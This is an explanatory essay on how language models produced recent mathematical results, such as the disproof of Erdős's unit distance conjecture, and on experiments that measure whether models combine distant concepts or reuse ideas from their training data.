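In 2026, a model joined two fields of mathematics to disprove Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on May 20. The internal model was built for general-purpose reasoning, with no special training for mathematics, and OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Nine mathematicians examined the proof closely and published a shorter version, with personal comments from each of them, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

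Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, since an interior point has four nearest neighbors and each pair involves two points.

On a grid with spacing 1, an interior point can have more neighbors at longer distances. It has 8 at distance √5, because there are eight ways to go one step along one axis and two along the other. It has 16 at distance √65, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and 32 at distance √1105. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √1105 turns that last distance into 1, so a large grid of n points contains close to 16n pairs at distance 1.

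Each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the count, as 17 does between 65 = 5 × 13 and 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17. But these primes keep getting larger. The next is 29, which gives 64 neighbors at a distance of about 179, and the grid has to be much wider than that before most points have all 64. The number of pairs grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

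The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that δ can be 0.014. Any fixed positive δ refutes the conjecture, though this gain is tiny in practice, since n^0.014 reaches 2 only when n is about 3 × 10²¹.

To see where the gain comes from, treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These numbers are the Gaussian integers, and the distance between two points is the size of their difference. Some ordinary primes have factors in this system, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Both factors have the same size, so dividing one by the other gives a number of size exactly 1:

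(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5.

Each prime that splits this way gives a choice between two factors, so it doubles the number of neighbors. With Gaussian integers, though, each prime gives only one such choice, so more choices require larger primes.

The way around this is to change the number system. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions, the roots of some equation, and everything that can be made from them by arithmetic. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one member. For example, the numbers a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, form a field of degree 2. In a field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime can split into f pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each pair gives 2^f combinations. The proof can therefore keep its primes fixed and let the degree of the field grow. The model used several primes, but Alon and colleagues needed only one, such as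 101.

There is a catch. In these larger fields, the factors are ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to any actual number in the field. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is called the class number, and only combinations from the same class yield actual numbers of size 1. If the proof allows each factor up to k times, there are k + 1 choices per pair, and the number of usable results is at least

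(k + 1)^f / h.

In most sequences of fields, h could grow fast enough to cancel the gain. Algebraic number theorists already knew of infinite towers of fields in which h is at most r^(2f), for a fixed r. In such a tower, the count is at least ((k + 1)/r²)^f, which grows exponentially once k is large enough.

The integers of these fields form a lattice in f complex dimensions, so the proof takes the lattice points within a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each to get points in the plane. It uses a type of field in which a number of size 1 in one coordinate has size 1 in all of them, so a unit step in the plane never corresponds to a large jump in the other dimensions.

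This yields at most C^f points, each with an average of at least B^f other points at distance 1. B and C are the same for every field in the tower, and B is greater than 1. Since B^f equals C^f raised to the power log B / log C, the gain in the exponent never shrinks. If B were 2 and C were 1,000, the gain would be about 0.1. The short proof guarantees a gain of only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough.

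### How the model reached number fields

OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, and Alon and colleagues quote the passage that introduces number fields. The model wrote that the best arrangements can always consist of algebraic numbers (roots of polynomial equations), though their degree might be enormous, and that this enormous degree could be a source of counterexamples. It then wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

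This looks very much like the combined mechanism. The problem mentions only points and distances, but the model recalled a fact about algebraic numbers, and the word "degree" seems to have led it to number fields. Once the term was in the context, the model could work on it.

Arul Shankar found that the model spent most of its chain of thought trying to find a counterexample, using ideas from many areas of mathematics. It went through these attempts quickly until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", and from there it worked out the proof methodically. This resembles Gwern's loop, except that the problem guided the choice of ideas and the same model discarded the poor ones as it went. A single chain of thought can therefore include both many tries and a filter, which makes them hard to separate from matching across the corpus.

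The geometry and number theory that the proof connects were also less distant than they sound. Erdős's grid leads to the Gaussian integers, the standard first example of integers in a number field. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had already used small primes that split in a similar counting argument for another purpose. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Others had used such towers to design codes and pack spheres in high dimensions. The new step was to let the degree go to infinity in a problem about the plane.

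Sawin explained why this step was hard to find even for someone who knew all the pieces. The natural way to generalize the grid is to choose one larger number field and take more and more of its integers. That gives Erdős's bound again for any field, so there is no sign that changing the field would help. The bound improves only if the region stays fixed while the field's degree grows.

Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using varying number fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. So at least one person had thought of the concepts together and dropped the idea. He lacked a reason to spend a long time on something that would probably fail, and there is less need for such a reason when a model makes the attempt, because failure matters less.

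Thomas Bloom listed four things that a mathematician would have had to do to find the construction:

- spend significant time on the problem
- try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed
- expect other number fields to be worth exploring
- know enough class field theory, the branch of number theory behind the towers, to finish the job

Only the last mainly concerns stored knowledge. The other three concern where a person puts time and effort, which neither interpolation within context nor matching across the corpus does much to explain.

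### How large was the step?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, proposed measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is k bits long and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t.

The first term is there because an expert can replace hints with guesses. Replacing 10 bits of hints takes 1,024 guesses, while replacing 40 bits takes about a trillion.

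For the unit distance problem, Gowers's first hint is to look for a counterexample. Choosing between a counterexample and a proof takes one bit in principle, but he counts surprising hints as longer. An expert who gave the conjecture a 5 per cent chance of being false would learn log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, from this hint. Another generic hint would lead from the grid to the Gaussian integers and on to larger number systems. Sawin suggested a third, to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. This might not be enough to finish the proof, but Gowers thinks the full set of hints would be fairly short because so many of the ideas were in the literature.

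Gowers suspects that the 2010s proof of Erdős's related conjecture on distinct distances, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, would need many more hints. He calls this speculation, and nobody has written the hint book needed to count them. The measure is still useful because it puts insight and persistence on the same scale. A model that can try a thousand directions doesn't need a ten-bit hint, so its success doesn't show that it had an equivalent insight.

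Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if a team with the expertise of the nine had looked for a counterexample a month earlier, it would have found one in about the time the nine spent on the AI's proof. One of the nine, Tsimerman, had come close but did not succeed. In Wood's scenario, the team would also already have Gowers's first hint, which is to look for a counterexample. Wood points out that without the AI's proof, nobody had a particular reason to assemble such a team or set it to work on this problem. She adds that a single success leaves out the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

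The written record may omit things that mattered. Readers of an abridged chain of thought can't count the abandoned ideas, and Gowers raises the possibility that a lot of "actual thought" takes place behind each written step. Claude 3.5 Haiku had its rhyme words active before it wrote the line leading up to them. Number fields could likewise have been active inside OpenAI's model before it mentioned them, in which case the sentence would report a match the model had already made. Some of the model's choices also remain unexplained. For example, it built its tower from steps of degree 3, though degree 2 is slightly simpler, and the only clue to the reason is a line about possible "nuisances".

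OpenAI could test how much the written sentence mattered by cutting the chain of thought just before it and having the model continue from there many times. If number fields appeared in nearly every run, the earlier context and the weights were already enough to produce the idea. If they appeared rarely, and the runs without them failed, the model found the idea by luck, and writing it down kept it in context for the later reasoning to use.

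### The proofs of October and November

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. In May, Gowers had been reassured by the explanation that a model might stumble on a counterexample without deep insight, but that explanation doesn't apply to most of these results. He had also predicted that harder kinds of solutions would soon follow.

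The release contains much less evidence about how the model found its ideas. Only ten proofs come with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other proofs, readers can see which ingredients the model used but not what led the model to them.

The best example of a distant match comes from the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer has a favorite trick from ergodic theory, the study of how changing systems behave in the long run. The trick replaces a manifold with a layered object described with measure theory, the general theory of length, area and volume. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. Both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, in Sauer's words, "could not be farther apart".

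The two problems are far from each other, but one may be closer to the trick than the other. Still, someone who knows the trick as well as anyone was stunned to find it in both problems, which is better evidence of distance than a score computed from word embeddings. The model had also attempted about 4,000 problems, so it had many chances to find a use for any given trick.

The most famous result in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the center line, at 1/2. Before October, nobody had excluded zeros from any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver at the edge. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof rules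 out a quarter of the strip.

Mathematicians had expected a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to require new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the AI's proof instead used hidden connections between old ones, and the number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Leech and colleagues quote a blunter social media verdict of "nothing much" on its originality. They note that the paper containing the proof also establishes a new sieve (a tool for picking out primes) but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

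The people who gave these verdicts agree that the proof combines known methods, but they differ over how much originality to grant a combination that everyone had missed. Some of the techniques came from Dunn and his colleague Maksym Radziwiłł, who work on closely related questions, so the combination was surprising but did not link distant ideas. It fits Boden's concept of combinational creativity well, but gives little support to the claim that models succeed mainly by linking remote fields.

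Frank Calegari, another number theorist, finds "tremendous ideas" in the October papers, along with terrible writing and poor attribution. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) writes that he learned mathematics among experts on three-dimensional spaces and went on to work in number theory. Although the two areas are deeply connected, he finds it hard to be an expert in both, "let alone pursue a crazy idea combining them". A language model is trained on the literature of both, and of many other pairs of fields.

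The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed on November 20. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude. It is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge had steered the work toward combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, so in this case a person put part of the combination into the context. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes his account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

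It is too early to say how original the rest is. Aaronson (2026) expects in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians will need years to distill the ideas. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, which this one doesn't yet do. Their objection is to the proof's value as an explanation, so the 17.4 million lines could still contain a new idea.

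Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. AlphaGo's move is the standard example of exploratory creativity, so the comparison would fit if the proof turns out to reach new ideas within the existing rules. For now, the comparison describes the result's impact better than its content.

### Whose ideas are they?

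Nestor Guillen, a mathematician writing before the October release, thinks his colleagues should take pride in such results. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) draws on an article by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and others, who regard large models as a cultural and social technology that gives people access to what others have worked out. On this view, a new idea in a model's output is a product of the mathematical community, whose papers supplied its parts. Guillen felt vindicated in September, when Tristan Buckmaster announced a breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow and gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

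The unit distance proof fits this view well, since much of it was already in print. But the view concerns where the ingredients came from, so it doesn't show whether the model blended concepts or joined distant ones, as both would draw on the community's papers. Shankar, who knows the same literature, credits the model with "original ingenious ideas" of its own. Shankar and this view can both be right if the parts came from the community and the model decided to combine them.

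The chain of thought suggests that the model used papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna for a headline result, and Victor Wang, another of the nine, asks whether they had considered that an AI might do this. Wood notes that the model's paper doesn't properly cite this and other closely related work. If a person had left out those references, she writes, mathematicians would assume that the person didn't know the work and had come up with the ideas independently. They can't assume that about a model that is in some sense familiar with all of it.

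## Tests that vary the distance between concepts

Sauer was surprised to find one trick in two unrelated problems, which shows that an expert thought the problems were far apart. An experiment on hundreds of pairs of concepts needs a numerical measure of distance instead, so that researchers can check whether a model's ideas get worse as the concepts being combined get farther apart.

### Turning distance into a number

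The usual measure relies on an embedding model, a network that converts a word or a longer text into a list of numbers called its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For two embeddings u and v,

distance = 1 − cos(u, v) = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

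Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose we use just three, standing for disease, food and blood. Let Raynaud's be (4, 0, 3), fish oil (0, 4, 3) and olive oil (0, 4, 1). For Raynaud's and fish oil, the dot product is 9 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 9/25 and the distance is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The distance between fish oil and olive oil is only 0.08, although olive oil was the placebo in the Raynaud's trial. Semantic distance measures how similar two topics are, which can be very different from whether one is useful for the other.

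Raw cosine distances are easy to misread. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *Do Embedding-Map Distances Guide LLM Ideation?*, found that two descriptions of video games on Steam had a median cosine of 0.41, whereas two random directions in the same space had a cosine near 0. Subtracting the average embedding from each one brought the typical cosine between texts close to 0. A distance of 0.6 can therefore mean that two texts have nothing in common beyond their kind. Distances are comparable only within one embedding model.

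Some creativity tests score only the distance between concepts. The Divergent Association Task asks for words that are as unrelated as possible and averages the distances between them. A program that picked words at random from a dictionary would do well. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) points out that researchers had not established whether such tests predict how creative a language model is on real tasks, and that there is limited evidence that they predict creativity in people.

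### What the shape of the curve would mean

If a model blends concepts, its ideas should get worse as the concepts get further apart in meaning. If it matches them, the quality of its ideas should depend instead on the number of steps between the concepts. A test could therefore use pairs that are all two steps apart, as fish oil and Raynaud's are, but that vary in how far apart they are in meaning. A drop in quality as that distance grows would favor blending, and no change would favor matching.

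Pairs chosen at random don't meet that condition. Two concepts that share many neighbors tend to have a short path between them, and they also tend to have similar embeddings because embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur. A model that only made joins would probably also do worse on distant pairs, because those pairs need more steps. A flat curve can also mislead if the task is so hard that the model fails at every distance.

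The results also depend on what counts as a good idea. People may call a combination original just because its concepts are far apart, so originality ratings can rise with distance while truth and usefulness fall. The embeddings used to measure distance also have to come from texts written before the discovery. Medical writing now mentions fish oil and Raynaud's together, which may make them look closer than they would have in 1986.

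### A backpack inspired by a cactus

Liu, Dubova and colleagues compared 140 people with seven models on product design in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), first posted in March 2026 as *Serendipity by Design*. The task was to invent new features for ten ordinary products, including a backpack, a sofa and a chef's knife. Half of the ideas had to draw on a randomly assigned source, such as a cactus, a hospital or a tornado. The other half had no source and started from an unmet need of the product's users.

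OpenAI's o3 rewrote all 2,800 ideas as short product descriptions that left out the source, so raters could not recognize an author by style. About ten people rated each idea from 1 to 5 on originality, feasibility, usefulness and whether it deserved investment.

A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93. The models' ideas were more original than people's with or without a source, but a random source did not improve them overall. With a source, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 3.83 and 3.76.

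To measure distance, Liu and colleagues compared the embeddings of up to 50 sentences from the Wikipedia articles on each product and source. More distant pairs led to more original ideas from both people and models. The groups differed in how distant a source had to be before it helped:

- **People** benefited from almost any source.
- **The seven models together** did worse with a source than without one when all pairs were included. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the closest fifth of the pairs.
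- **o3 and Claude Sonnet 4** gained nothing on average. They gained 0.12 points on the more distant half of the pairs and 0.24 on the most distant tenth.

The last figure is based on only 20 ideas, because each of the two models produced one idea per pair and the most distant tenth contains 10 of the 100 pairs. It is also less reliable because the researchers chose these models for having the highest scores and tried several overlapping cut-offs. The evidence for the general upward slope across all seven models is stronger.

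Originality that rises with distance is consistent with blending, because a mixture of distant things is also unexpected. For example, someone whose source was a pickle proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed, which scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Plotting usefulness against distance would be a better test, but the published curves show only originality. A distant source also does not guarantee an original idea. In the August version of Liu and colleagues' paper, someone who had to draw on government for a chef's knife proposed a sharp knife that cuts well.

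People and models also used the sources differently, which is more relevant to the two accounts. People tended to transfer surface features, such as painting a car the color of a pickle, while models tended to transfer a mechanism. One gave the car tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches, and another gave a backpack fins that collect drinking water from the air, as a cactus does. Transferring a mechanism is closer to a join than to a blend, because preservation or water collection connects the two things as a bridge entity does. Among people's ideas, those that transferred more structure were rated more useful.

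The paper's first author scored all 1,400 of these transfers alone, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The difference also isn't a fixed limit of the models, since several of them produced pickle-green cars too when the researchers asked them to answer as an artist attentive to how things look and feel.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a random source helps models little because they already produce fairly remote ideas without one. The three models whose training data size is public were trained on 15 to 18 trillion tokens, whereas a person encounters perhaps 1.7 billion words by the age of 60. But the best models gained most from a distant source, when they should have gained least if broad knowledge were the whole explanation. They may be better at using a source once they have it.

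### A blue whale and a mattress

Kombine is a benchmark with separate tasks for joining and blending. It comes from Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, specifically from the sixth version of that paper, dated October 7, 2026. Each item pairs two of 283 well-known things from different fields, such as a blue whale and a mattress. There are three tasks, and the last two require an invention:

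- **Association:** link the two things by chains of true facts that pass through remote and uncommon concepts.
- **Analogy:** describe each thing with a chain of facts, using the same relations in both chains, then carry a concept from one field across to invent something in the other.
- **Blending:** fuse the two into one new concept, with at least one property that both inputs shape and one that neither has alone. The prompt's example is a cyborg, which regulates itself as both organisms and machines do.

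Language models judge whether the facts are true and the inventions coherent. Distances between embeddings determine the scores for surprise and originality. Schapiro and colleagues tested 35 models and 75 people. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest overall score, at 55.2 per cent of the maximum, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 54.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 52.0. People averaged 13.7 per cent, below every model.

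Even so, people may have thought of connections that were just as surprising. On the association task, every model's surprise score is between 63 and 71 per cent of its score for factual truth, and for people it is 63 per cent. That pattern would arise if false answers scored zero on everything and true answers were about equally surprising whoever gave them. The ranking would then mostly reflect how often answers were valid. People gave few valid answers, perhaps partly because the task requires strict chains of short statements, which come much more naturally to a language model.

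On average, the models scored 10 to 16 percentage points higher on association and analogy than on blending. Association is a form of joining, so the gap could mean that models are better at joining concepts than at blending them. Because the tasks have different standards, it could also mean only that the standard for blends is stricter. The strongest model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 64.8 per cent on blending and 45.4 on association. Small differences mean little in any case, because a human rater agreed with the majority of the judging models on only 66 per cent of a sample of judgments.

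About one in five invented concepts reused a property that another model had invented for the same pair. This overlap was 14 times as common with blends as with analogies, and 2.3 times as likely between models from the same company as between models from different ones. Blends may overlap more because the two named inputs largely determine the result, while an analogy lets the model choose which concept to carry across. That would fit interpolation within context, but the overlap would also fit matching across the corpus, since models trained on much of the same text may find the same connections between concepts.

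Kombine compares models on distant pairs. It doesn't show whether models do worse as the distance between the two inputs grows, because Schapiro and colleagues did not plot scores against it.

### Paths through an invented world

In the September 2025 version of the same paper, small transformers had to find a path between two named concepts. The concepts were 17,576 three-letter codes, from AAA to ZZZ, with 52,728 random links between them, each labelled with a random letter. The codes had no meaning, so two of them could be many steps apart without being far apart in meaning. This removes one of the main confounds in experiments with real concepts.

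The training data included every individual link and many longer paths. The researchers excluded the test's endpoint pairs from the training data, so a model had to build each connection from links it had learned elsewhere. Some questions also required or forbade certain labels. These constraints stood in for usefulness, much as a research proposal might have to include a fair comparison and avoid expensive equipment.

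The paths became less novel as the number of constraints rose. Models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters all showed this trade-off, and size did not reduce it. Among models with 100 million parameters, those with about eight layers did best, while those with two to four or with twelve or more did clearly worse. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that shallow networks have too few layers to work through a chain of links, and that very deep ones become too narrow to represent enough concepts.

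The trade-off may not carry over to current models, which are thousands of times larger. In the product study, more original ideas were much less feasible (a correlation of −0.74) but hardly less useful (−0.08). Whether more novel ideas score worse therefore depends a lot on whether one measures feasibility or usefulness.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the model is given neither of the two concepts it has to connect. In this task, sibling discovery, an invented graph links each parent to a set of children. If blood viscosity were a parent, Raynaud's and fish oil would be two of its children. Each training example gives two children followed by the parent they share, and the model then has to produce new examples. In a harder task, triangle discovery, the model has to produce three items that are all linked to one another.

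The score is

creativity = (number of different outputs that are valid and new) / (total number of outputs).

If 600 of 1,000 outputs are valid, but 250 of those are copies from the training data and another 100 repeat earlier outputs, the remaining 250 give a score of 0.25. The measure penalizes invalid outputs, memorization and repetition.

Models trained the usual way, to predict the next token, scored lower and copied more than models trained to predict several tokens together. This is because the two siblings come before their parent in the training sequence, although a model should choose the parent before it writes either sibling. Next-token training gives the model the correct earlier tokens at each step, so when it has to predict the parent, it can easily look it up from the siblings. Training therefore does little to teach the model to choose the parent in advance.

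Without the parent as a guide, the model has to learn which children go together, and there are many more pairs of children than links between parent and child. A parent with 500 children has 500 links but 249,500 ordered pairs. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore describe next-token training as inefficient with data on these tasks rather than incapable of them.

Nagarajan and colleagues tried two alternatives to next-token prediction. In teacherless training, the model predicts the whole sequence without seeing the correct earlier tokens. Text diffusion models refine all the tokens of a sequence together. Teacherless training raised the creativity score of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on all four tasks in the study. Nagarajan and colleagues also trained models with a random string at the start of each example. These models produced varied outputs even when the software always picked the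 most probable token, as if the string had selected a plan.

Nagarajan and colleagues expected next-token training to do better if the parent came first, since the model could then choose children to fit it. A chain of thought allows that order, because the model can write "blood viscosity" before it states its idea. The weakness this experiment exposed may therefore matter less in models that reason before they answer, if they can put the plan into words.

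### Human ideas at different distances

Theories of human creativity, such as Mednick's, suggest that combining more distant concepts should produce better ideas. Chan and Schunn (2015), in *The importance of iteration in creative conceptual combination*, tested this on OpenIDEO, a website where volunteers work on social problems such as electronic waste. Contributors post examples of how others have solved similar problems, then propose solutions and cite the examples that inspired them. An expert panel shortlists the most promising proposals. Chan and Schunn used a topic model, which infers a text's subjects from words that tend to occur together, to measure how far apart the cited examples were.

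Across 456 proposals for 12 problems, the distance between the examples a proposal cited had no average effect on its chance of being shortlisted. The estimated effect was positive for six problems and negative for six. Proposals did seem more likely to be shortlisted when they built on proposals from one or more generations earlier that had combined distant examples. In a sample of 522 proposals, an increase of 0.1 in this indirect distance was associated with an increase in the chance of being shortlisted from 13 to 19 per cent.

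Chan and Schunn conclude that distant combinations start out as a mixture of good and bad ideas, and that people need time to select and improve the good ones. The evidence for the indirect effect is suggestive at best (p = 0.07). They report that the effect was positive for all 12 problems, but their statistical method pulls each problem's estimate toward the overall average, so the 12 results aren't independent confirmations. Contributors also chose their own combinations, and people who draw on distant examples may differ in other ways.

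If the conclusion is right, one-shot tests such as Kombine and the product study could underestimate the value of distant combinations. The original human ideas that raters found useless might have been good starting points, and so might the first attempts of a model that had no chance to revise them.

In the conference abstract *A 'sweet spot' for creative ideation*, Orwig, Luchini and colleagues (2025) looked for the best distance between a prompt and a response. They reanalyzed 10,254 human responses from three tasks: finding unusual uses for objects, asking questions and making up metaphors. Creativity ratings rose with the cosine distance between the embeddings of the prompt and the response, then leveled off at about 0.9 to 1. Orwig and colleagues call this a sweet spot, although they describe a plateau rather than a peak. A cosine distance of 1 means that the embeddings are at right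 angles, so ratings kept rising until the prompt and response were almost unrelated by this measure.

The distance reported in the abstract is from a prompt to a person's answer, not between two concepts that someone combined. Aguilar Martín gave language models inspiration material at graded distances and found no sign that a middle distance was best. But the scoring method failed its own validation because it separated real games from generated ideas mainly by format. The result therefore neither supports nor rules out the idea that a middle distance is best for models.

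### Finding a partner, not just joining it

Kombine, the product study and the path experiment all name both concepts in the prompt, so they are tests of closed discovery. None of them tests whether a model would think of the second concept on its own, as Swanson had to.

A popular proposal for finding distant ideas is to have software pick an empty spot on an embedding map of existing work and have a language model describe what would belong there. Aguilar Martín tested this on video games and computer science papers with two 2026 models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The software showed a model the items nearest to the target and scored each attempt by its closeness to the target. When Aguilar Martín swapped in the neighbors of a different target, the descriptions moved toward those neighbors in all six sets of targets. The models were largely following what was in their context, as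 interpolation within context predicts.

The emptiest regions also contained no ideas. The remote targets were random directions far from everything on the map, and no game or paper that appeared later had a cosine above about 0.10 with them. Gaps between existing items were more promising. When the target was in a gap, a search without neighbors in the prompt produced coherent text that was usually a little closer to the target than any existing item.

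In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, two older models, GPT-4o and OLMo 7B, read a single computer science paper and proposed a continuation. Their proposals were closer to the original than the papers that later cited it, by 0.149 on the distance scale. This suggests that models search near what they have read. However, a paper may cite another only in passing, and the gap shrank to 0.048 when the comparison included only papers that actually continued the original work. The experiment also doesn't show whether ideas farther from the original would have been better.

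A direct test of whether models can find new connections would use sets of three real concepts: a starting point such as Raynaud's, a bridge and a partner. Many documents would connect the bridge to each of the other two, but no document would mention the starting point and the partner together. Researchers would choose some partners that are close in meaning to the starting point and others that are distant. They would also include chains with two bridges, and match the sets on how often each link appears in the training text.

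The prompt would name only the starting point. Researchers would ask the question, say, 1,000 times and count how often the partner appears. They would need the same count for unrelated questions, because models give some answers often whatever the question. If fish oil appeared in 30 of 1,000 answers about Raynaud's and 28 of 1,000 about sprained ankles, the Raynaud's count would just reflect a general tendency to suggest fish oil.

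A separate prompt would name both the starting concept and a possible partner, which would be the real one half the time and a decoy the other half. The model would have to judge whether the pair was promising. If it judged correctly 90 per cent of the time but, given only the starting concept, suggested the right partner no more often than chance, it could connect the two concepts but not find the partner itself. Running every test with and without a chain of thought would show whether the model has to write down the link between the concepts before answering.

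For the prompt that names only the starting point, the two accounts predict different results:

| Starting point and partner | If the model blends | If the model joins |
|---|---|---|
| Close in meaning, two steps apart | Finds the partner often | Finds the partner often |
| Far apart in meaning, two steps apart | Finds it rarely | Finds it often |
| Close in meaning, three steps apart | Finds it often | Finds it less often |
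| Far apart in meaning, three steps apart | Finds it rarely | Finds it less often |

The two middle rows matter most, because their concepts are either close in meaning but many steps apart, or distant in meaning but few steps apart. Concepts that are close in meaning but three steps apart will be hard to find, since similar things usually have a neighbor in common. The researchers would also have to check that no document in the model's training text had already made the connection, and few developers publish that text.

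## Checking ideas against what the model was trained on

When a developer publishes a model's training text, anyone can search it for a connection between concepts that the model seems to have invented. Searching for the exact words is easy, but it is a poor test of whether the idea is new.

### Searching for the same words

An n-gram is a run of n words in a row. Researchers measure how new a text is by the share of its n-grams that don't appear in the training corpus. Suppose the corpus contains "fish oil may help people with arthritis" and "warm gloves may help people with Raynaud's", and a model writes "fish oil may help people with Raynaud's". Every run of up to five words in the model's sentence appears in the corpus. The shortest new run is "oil may help people with Raynaud's", at six words. A measure that uses n-grams of five words or fewer would therefore find nothing new in the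 sentence, even though its claim is new.

Paraphrase causes the opposite error. If a model reworded a paper's claim about fish oil and Raynaud's as "Marine lipid capsules could ease cold-induced spasms in the fingers," it would get the highest score for novelty, even though the claim is almost the same.

*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023) is the best-known early study of this kind. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues applied their method, RAVEN, to four kinds of model, the largest of which was GPT-2. For each prompt, they compared the model's continuation with the one a person had written. In the models trained on Wikipedia, 2 to 3 per cent of two-word sequences were new, meaning absent from the training data, against 6 per cent in the human text. For sequences longer than six words, the models' text had a larger share of new ones than the human text. GPT-2 still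 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words, so a low average rate of copying doesn't guarantee that any particular passage is original.

In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which makes such searches practical for its OLMo models. Within seconds, it searches trillions of tokens of training text for word-for-word matches with passages in an answer and shows the documents that contain them. It's a good way to catch recitation, but it has the same trouble with paraphrase. A match also doesn't prove that the model relied on that document.

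Searching for documents that mention both concepts, as Yang and colleagues did for their two-hop questions, works better for checking a link between two concepts, provided that the search covers every name for both in every language. Someone still has to read the results, because a document that mentions both Raynaud's and fish oil may list them without connecting them.

### Asking experts where an idea came from

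Experts can recognize an old method under a new name, but whether they do seems to depend heavily on being told to look. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues had researchers rate proposals on language technology without knowing whether a person or a model had written them, and the researchers judged the model's proposals more novel. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi instead asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source.

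The experts examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with Si's software and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four were examples that Si's group had published, and ten were papers by an automated system, The AI Scientist. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant a large part of it combined two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers who wrote the suspected sources, and these researchers confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24 per cent. Including cases in which the researchers could not be reached, the figure was 36 per cent. Only two documents received the score for complete originality.

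One of the confirmed cases, from Si's published examples, proposed using a "resonance graph" to measure how certain a language model is of its answers. The reviewers in the original study had not noticed that this graph corresponded to the weighted adjacency matrix in an earlier paper.

Software also often missed copied ideas. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the copying 89 per cent of the time when it was shown the source alongside the proposal, but only 51 per cent of the time when it had to find the source with a search engine. Turnitin, a commercial service, caught none of the 36 proposals they tried it on.

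The 24 per cent may be too high, because people told to find plagiarism may find too much of it. In four cases, the source paper's authors cut the expert's score by two points or more. The experts also didn't score any proposals written by people. Researchers reinvent old methods too, so nobody can tell from this study whether models do it more often.

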